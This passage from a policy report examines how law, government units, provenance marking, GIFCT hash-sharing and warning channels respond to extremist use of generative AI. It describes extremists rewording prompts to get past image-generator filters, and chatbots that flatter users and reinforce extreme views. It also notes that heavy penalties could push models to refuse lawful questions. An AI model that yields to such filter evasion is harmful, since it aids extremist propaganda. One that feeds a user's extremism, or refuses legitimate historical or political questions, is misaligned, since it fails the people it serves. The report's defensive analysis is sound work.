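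Allen wants lawmakers to consider Hall's suggestion of a new offence of making or supplying a program "specifically designed to stir up hatred" over race, religion or sexuality. The words "specifically designed" would protect the maker of a general chatbot that produces hateful content. Courts would still have to decide whether a character's creator was a recruiter or a teenager making a tasteless joke. Companies can act sooner than Parliament, but Allen found their priorities odd. Character.AI removed Disney characters after a copyright complaint, while many characters based on real extremists stayed up. He thought its decision to bar under-18s was blunt but useful, and welcomed it.

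Varga is more worried about ordinary chatbots that no extremist designed. They tend to agree with their users, who may grow attached to them and treat each extreme statement as the starting point for the next. Because the chatbot reflects the user's words, the resulting beliefs feel like the user's own, and counter-extremism programmes have no recruiter to discredit. This framework is Varga's own, and he accepts that the recent cases do not prove a single causal path.

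Varga wants companies to look for patterns across weeks of conversation, such as growing fixation or rehearsal of an attack. OpenAI reported in April 2026 that it had done something similar by strengthening ChatGPT's recognition of warning signs across long conversations. Varga also calls for research that follows people before an attack, which is a sensible condition for expanding such monitoring.

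### Public education and government units

In *AI Jihad*, Siegel (2024) asks governments to teach people how propaganda works as well as how to spot fakes. He had watched supporters of al-Qaeda and Islamic State spread videos in which YouTubers and cartoon characters such as SpongeBob appeared to sing battle hymns. Some of these videos drew hundreds of thousands of views. Viewers already know that a cartoon character is not a jihadist. The videos work because they are funny and familiar, so lessons in detecting forgeries would not address their appeal.

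Siegel cites Estonia and Taiwan as governments that already invest heavily in such education. They did so in response to influence operations, and he offers no evidence that the lessons make anyone less likely to join a violent group. He also wants defence departments to fund the lessons, which may be unwise because the people who most need them include those who distrust the state. In *Malicious Use of AI and the Race to Respond*, Blasiak (2025) argues more modestly that media literacy and watermarks each have limits but can reinforce each other.

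Heath wants permanent units for terrorism risk inside the EU AI Office, Britain's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and similar bodies in countries such as China, India and Brazil. Their staff would assess the risk, test AI models and develop benchmarks. He wants stable funding because a unit that depends on a clause in a spending bill can disappear after an election. He suggests modelling the units on Europol's Internet Referral Unit, which reports terrorist material to platforms, and a UN research centre on AI and robotics.

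The best argument for such units is that officials who understand AI and officials who understand terrorism otherwise leave the problem to each other. But a unit has only the powers of its parent body, and of the bodies Heath reviewed, only the EU AI Office can compel a developer to provide access to its models or pay a fine. Units elsewhere would depend on companies' goodwill. Rebecca Hersman, a security expert quoted by the Washington Examiner, has proposed an AI threat fusion centre to bring together information scattered among agencies, companies and researchers. In a small country, one such centre might be a better use of money than a specialist unit inside an AI institute. Heath describes no existing unit of the kind he proposes, so this report treats his proposal as not taken up.

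### What the law requires

Heath also reviewed the existing laws and guidance, and found little that obliges developers to deal with terrorism as such.

| Measure | Status in August 2026 | What it requires on terrorism |
|---|---|---|
| Code of practice for general-purpose models under the EU AI Act | In operation | No separate terrorism category; covers mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation |
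| EU one-hour rule | In force | Platforms must remove terrorist content within an hour of an official alert |
| UK Online Safety Act | In force | Platforms must remove terrorist content |
| UK AI Security Institute and US CAISI | Operating | Nothing binding; they test some companies' models by agreement |
| US Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act | Proposed | Annual reports to Congress; no duties for developers |
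| UN guide on AI and preventing violent extremism | Published | Nothing binding; advice and a risk-assessment template for practitioners |

Of the measures here, only the two removal laws impose a binding duty specifically about terrorism, and they apply after somebody has posted the material. A company that both develops models and runs a platform must obey them as a platform operator, but they do not cover what its model may write in a private conversation.

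The EU code comes closest to binding developers. Signing it is voluntary, but it helps companies show that they meet the AI Act's legal duties, which the AI Office can enforce. But like the companies' own risk frameworks, the code leaves out attacks with ordinary weapons. The American bill would produce information without changing any model. The United States and EU members can take the harsher step of restricting exports of technology that might help terrorists. Heath knew of no case where they had restricted an AI model on those grounds, although the US temporarily imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

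Any law that went further would need to define terrorism or extremism, and a broad definition could do harm. Blasiak warns that strict deadlines push companies to delete lawful material in borderline cases, citing France's Loi Avia, an online hate law struck down for overreach. Heath notes that Russia and Sri Lanka have restricted major platforms over alleged support for extremism or misinformation about attacks. A chatbot provider facing large fines would have a strong incentive to refuse questions about Hamas, Kurdish separatism or the history of the IRA, and its users would seldom know what information had been withheld.

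This objection is strongest against duties to remove content or report people. A looser definition could be acceptable in a law that only required developers to test for terrorist misuse and publish a summary. Overbroad testing would waste some money, but it would not silence anyone unless developers responded by making their models refuse more.

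## Recognising extremist AI content and sharing warnings

Some extremist content will get past a developer's safeguards and usage rules, and platforms then have to recognise it. They can use provenance data and watermarks to check whether AI made a file, hash-sharing to check whether it copies known terrorist material, and threat intelligence to check whether it fits a known pattern of misuse. The result of one check doesn't determine the others, since the Christchurch livestream is terrorist material that AI didn't make, and most AI videos have nothing to do with terrorism.

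### Marking what AI has made

Provenance data is a record attached to a file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. An image generator that follows it writes a statement naming the tool that made the image, computes a fingerprint of the image, and signs both with a secret digital key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the statement came from the company behind the generator and that nobody has changed the image since. Editing software can add its own signed entries, so the record becomes a history of the file.

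A file's signed provenance record is easy to lose, because a screenshot copies the picture without it and some platforms strip such data when they compress an upload. A platform can therefore infer almost nothing from a missing record. It can use a valid record to confirm who signed the file, but not whether the scene in it happened.

A hidden watermark is part of the content itself. The generator makes small changes to the pixels or sound that people do not notice but a matching detector can find. The mark can survive a screenshot, but heavy editing or running the image through another AI model can destroy it. A detector normally recognises only its own company's mark. Someone who runs an open-weight model can often remove the step that adds the watermark.

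Large developers use both methods. OpenAI began attaching C2PA data to images in 2024, and Google introduced its hidden watermark, SynthID, in 2023. TikTok (2025) reported extending C2PA records to more features and adding a visible watermark to AI content made with its own camera. Creators labelled more than 8.7 million AI videos, up 36%, and TikTok labelled about 5.5 million automatically, up 81%. The total was about 14 million labels, up about 50%. Some of the rise may reflect people making more AI videos.

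These counts do not measure what share of AI content carries a label. In a 2025 German study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism, only 4% of posts were labelled. The study predates the EU's marking duties, so it provides a baseline but does not measure practice in late 2026.

Those duties come from Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of generators to mark their output in machine-readable form and people who use AI professionally to disclose deepfakes. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date, although in late 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market more time. Marking is in use and, at least for new generators sold in the EU, required by law, but extremists may still remove the marks.

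### Whether labels weaken propaganda

Minniti (2025), in *Automated Recruitment*, asks technology companies to develop content authentication as well as better detection. He describes an AI-generated news bulletin about the March 2024 attack on a Moscow concert hall. Its makers altered footage to make an explosion look larger and invented speeches by Russian politicians that suggested the government was about to collapse. Such propaganda depends on viewers believing it, so a reliable label would weaken it.

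Siegel studied propaganda that does not need to be believed to work. In December 2023 a Hamas spokesman claimed that Israeli soldiers wore nappies. Social media users spread the claim with AI images and cloned voices, which reached a wide audience even though they were plainly artificial. Siegel concludes that labels and watermarks would do little against such campaigns. His examples show that obvious fakes can spread, but he did not compare labelled with unlabelled versions or measure what viewers came to believe.

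A later case supports him, although Daria Alexe, who wrote about it for GNET in late 2025, draws a different lesson. She examined clips that use a clone of Adolf Hitler's voice to deliver his speeches in English. According to a 2024 ISD report that she cites, such videos had more than 50 million views. Hitler gave the speeches in German, so many viewers must know that the voice is synthetic. The admiring comments Alexe quotes, including one calling him a "Prophet", are about his ideas. She still wants platforms to work with C2PA on common detection systems, because most moderation focuses on images and symbols and misses synthetic speech.

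Labels are therefore useful against forged news but much less so against songs, jokes and speeches. Watermarks can also help developers trace misuse. If a platform finds an extremist clip with a developer's watermark, the developer learns that someone used its tool and can look for the account. Siegel's objection does not apply to this use. However, a government could demand the same search to find a satirist.

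AI origin is also a poor reason to remove content. TikTok removed fewer than 25,000 AI videos for breaking its rules, compared with about 14 million AI labels, and those removals covered violations of every kind. Minniti warns of false positives and of harm to privacy if companies expand surveillance without safeguards.

### Matching copies of known material

A hash is a string of digits computed from a file, which serves as its fingerprint. According to GIFCT, companies use its shared database in four steps:

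1. A member company finds terrorist material on its service and computes a hash.
2. If the material meets GIFCT's inclusion rules, the company adds the hash to the database, without any user data.
3. When someone uploads a file to another member's platform, that platform computes a hash and compares it with the database.
4. If the hashes match, staff look at the file and decide what to do under their own rules.

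The database holds two kinds of hash. A cryptographic hash matches only identical files, because changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash. Perceptual hashing gives similar-looking images similar digits, so a platform can also find edited copies by setting a threshold for how many digits may differ.

In a hypothetical example, a platform gives each image a 16-digit fingerprint and counts two images as a match if their fingerprints differ in no more than three digits.

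| Image | Fingerprint | Digits that differ | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known propaganda poster | 1011 0010 1110 0101 | – | – |
| The same poster, compressed and with a small logo added | 1011 0110 1110 0100 | 2 | Yes |
| A newly generated poster on the same theme | 0110 1011 0100 1101 | 8 | No |

Raising the threshold to eight would catch the new poster, but it would also match about 60% of unrelated images if their digits were random. Even a threshold of three would wrongly match about 1%, which is far too many for a platform that receives millions of uploads. Real systems use much longer fingerprints, but the same trade-off remains. Thorley (2023), then GIFCT's director of technology, explains in *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism* that perceptual hashes find more variants than cryptographic ones but produce more mistakes and need more computing.

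When an original poster first appears, it does not match anything on a list of old files, so its maker does not need to disguise it. Criezis (2024), in *AI Caliphate*, shows how much new material one person can produce. She collected 286 images made or enhanced with AI from accounts that mostly supported Islamic State, on services including Instagram and Pinterest. A single supporter had posted 215 of them, combining AI with hand drawing and photo editing.

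The list can still help with later copies. In about 22% of the images, the supporters had blurred the Islamic State flag or covered it with a sticker. The most active supporter did this on Instagram but posted clear versions on Pinterest and the art site Pixiv. GIFCT lists Instagram and Pinterest, but not Pixiv, among the services that use the database or connect to it. If Pinterest had found the clear version and shared its hash, Instagram might have caught the blurred copy.

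Some of the images would probably never have qualified for the database. Criezis notes that the 28 images from an account raising funds for camps in Syria and eight of the nine from another account were not explicitly pro-Islamic State. A platform could ban an account for its other posts but would have little reason to tell competitors that these images were terrorist material.

AI can also disguise old propaganda. Tech Against Terrorism's *Terrorist Use of Generative AI* warns that a user could turn one image into thousands of variants that no longer match the original. The organisation had analysed 5,000 pieces of AI-generated content from extremist spaces, but it describes these variants as a possibility and does not say how often they would escape detection.

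Developers of image and video generators could catch some of these variants earlier by checking uploads against a list of known terrorist material before the tool edits them. To make a variant, the user often has to upload the original file, which still matches its hash. These checks would not stop people who run models on their own computers or who start from a written description.

For material with no known original, platforms need software that can analyse the meaning of an image or text. Tech Against Terrorism proposes using generative AI for this, especially on platforms too small to build their own systems. Such software could recognise an Islamic State flag in a new picture, but it could also misclassify a news report or history lecture that shows the flag, so it is better suited to selecting files for staff to review than to deleting them automatically.

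### What GIFCT's database contains

At the end of 2025 the database held about 2.4 million hashes of about 408,000 distinct items: 329,000 images, 79,000 videos and 200 texts. Members had added about 123,500 hashes during the year, but the number of distinct items barely grew, even though AI made new propaganda easier to produce. In its report on 2024, GIFCT (2025) had also counted about 408,000 distinct items, after a rise of 38,000 that year. The hashes added in 2025 may have been mostly for new versions of known material, or new items may have replaced ones that members removed.

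The database originally covered only images and videos from groups on the UN sanctions list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State. In 2019, GIFCT added footage filmed by attackers, and later their manifestos and branded propaganda. Under the current rules, whether an item qualifies depends on who produced it, what kind of terrorist behaviour it involves and whether it comes from an attack for which GIFCT activated its emergency procedure. It does not depend on how the item was made, so an AI-generated image can qualify. GIFCT's figures on the database do not separate AI-made items from the rest, so it is impossible to tell how many have qualified.

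The Hitler clips show the limits of these rules. Alexe recommends shared databases, modelled on GIFCT's, to stop banned clips from reappearing on other sites. One TikTok video she describes had 548,000 views before its removal, and users kept reposting it. But the clips show a soft silhouette and no Nazi symbols, whereas GIFCT's database is meant for severe material on which members broadly agree. The database also has no category for audio, so someone could avoid a match by putting the same cloned speech over different pictures. Thorley called audio a gap in 2023, and GIFCT made it a topic for a new working group in 2026.

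Membership does not guarantee that a company uses the database. Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft all belong to GIFCT, directly or through their services. GIFCT does not name OpenAI among the companies that joined in 2024 or 2025, and Heath writes only that nearly all the AI labs or their parent companies are members. Google, Meta and Microsoft appear on the list of database users, but Anthropic does not. The listed users focus mainly on content that people post, so the absence of a chatbot company is less surprising. TikTok, which joined GIFCT in 2025, is also missing from the list.

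Outsiders have little means of checking the contents of GIFCT's hash-sharing database, because only GIFCT and members that have signed its information-sharing agreement have access. Members can record whether they agree with a hash and its labels, but at the end of 2025 only about 2% of hashes had such feedback, the same share as a year earlier. Most of the feedback was favourable, but more than 2.3 million hashes had none. About three-quarters of the behavioural labels are for glorifying terrorist acts, a category more open to disagreement than footage of a killing.

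Retention rules also make auditing harder, because a company may have to delete the original file after a set period, and an auditor cannot check a hash without its file. Members may remove hashes whose files have been deleted, but do not have to. START, an American research consortium on terrorism, made recommendations on transparency and accuracy as part of GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review*, and GIFCT undertook to implement them during 2025. GIFCT's statistics for the end of that year still do not include a rate of wrong matches.

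Human review provides some protection against mistakes, because adding a hash does not remove anything from another company's platform and each company decides how to act on a match. A match does not show whether the footage was posted by an attacker's supporter or by a journalist, so the protection depends on each company's staff and rules.

The privacy risk is smaller but real. GIFCT states on its page about the database that nobody can reverse a hash to recreate the original, but Thorley mentioned signs that AI could reverse some types of hash.

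### Warning others about misuse

Heath proposes a channel for sharing information about how people misuse AI models, rather than about files, as hash-sharing does. He takes the idea from information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), through which companies in an industry warn each other of threats such as cyberattacks. AI developers, platforms and governments would submit their findings, analysts would check them, and the channel would distribute the results to those who could act on them. It would cover methods of getting round safeguards, signs of misuse and ways to trace synthetic media.

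Criezis had already found that supporters experimented with wording until a generator produced the image they wanted, and that they could easily replace a blocked term such as "Islamic State" with another phrase. She asked companies to identify the phrases that work. Under Heath's scheme, a developer that discovered one could submit it without the user's name. Analysts would test it on other companies' models and warn those that were vulnerable, so one warning could prevent many new images.

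A similar scheme already operates for child safety. Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* describes a programme whose 31 enrolled companies shared 983,602 signals that year. Most were web addresses and hashes, but 32,729 were keywords and prompts for generative AI. Tech Coalition's *Tech industry more than doubles child safety improvements in 2025* reports 5,000 AI-related signals, 17 times as many as in 2024. Lantern shows that competing companies can exchange such information, although AI still accounts for only about 0.5% of the total. Sharing signals about terrorism would be harder, because the definition of terrorism is more disputed than that of child abuse.

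Sharing prompts also carries risks that sharing hashes does not. A prompt may contain a name, an address or an account of someone's mental state, so the sender would have to remove personal details first. Attackers could use a leaked list of working prompts as a manual. Phrases that extremists favour may also be common among researchers and reporters, whose requests would be refused across the industry if every company blocked those phrases. Heath's validation stage could reduce wrongful blocks if the analysts tested each pattern on innocent requests as well as harmful ones.

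GIFCT already runs a warning system for attacks. In 2025 its members exchanged information about 113 violent incidents, and it activated its emergency procedure for 14 of them. After an attacker livestreamed a stabbing in Odintsovo, near Moscow, on 16 December, members added 6,652 hashes of the footage by the end of the year. Since September 2025 the procedure has also covered attackers who leave a significant online trail but no footage. Such an alert could prompt an AI developer to search for the attacker's accounts, which would help an investigation but come too late to prevent the attack.

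GIFCT's planned knowledge hub would come closer to Heath's idea. According to the AI working group's report (GIFCT, 2025), besides the shared test scenarios, the hub would hold a dataset organised by incident type, research updates, and threat indicators that members could exchange. GIFCT has already launched Compass, a members' portal with more than 160 guides, bulletins and other resources, but developers cannot use this library to learn which prompts have recently got past a competitor's filter.

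GIFCT's membership rules limit what any channel it hosts could achieve. Applicants must publish transparency reports, have a system for user appeals and formally commit to human rights, among other things. These are reasonable conditions for access to sensitive information, but they exclude some of the badly prepared start-ups that extremists are likely to seek out. The working group found limited uptake of collaborative measures among small AI firms. A channel could send those firms simplified warnings without giving them full access.

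Tech Against Terrorism could reach some of these companies. It alerts companies that host terrorist content and offers platforms a hash list, which it reports contains 213,512 hashed items drawn from an archive of 53,990 verified files. The list is much smaller than GIFCT's, but staff can check a disputed hash against the original file in the archive. Both services are running, but they suit companies that host files better than those that run chatbots. An AI developer can do little with an alert that a web page contains terrorist material unless the alert also identifies the tool that made the material.

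Until GIFCT redesigned its membership programme in late 2024, Tech Against Terrorism helped it advise companies that wanted to join. GIFCT now advises them itself. A small company may therefore have to deal with both organisations and connect to two databases. A common format for hashes and warnings would reduce this burden.

GIFCT's most ambitious plan is to map how users move between platforms, for example from a public video to a private chat group. It wants to find coordinated campaigns without exposing anyone's identity, and would begin with pilots on propaganda and recruitment. This mapping is one of the topics for GIFCT's new working group on signals. The map would be more intrusive than a list of files or prompts, because a person's path through several services can identify them even after a company has removed their name. A sensible pilot would use only combined figures for large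 groups of users and have an outside auditor try to identify individuals before any wider release.
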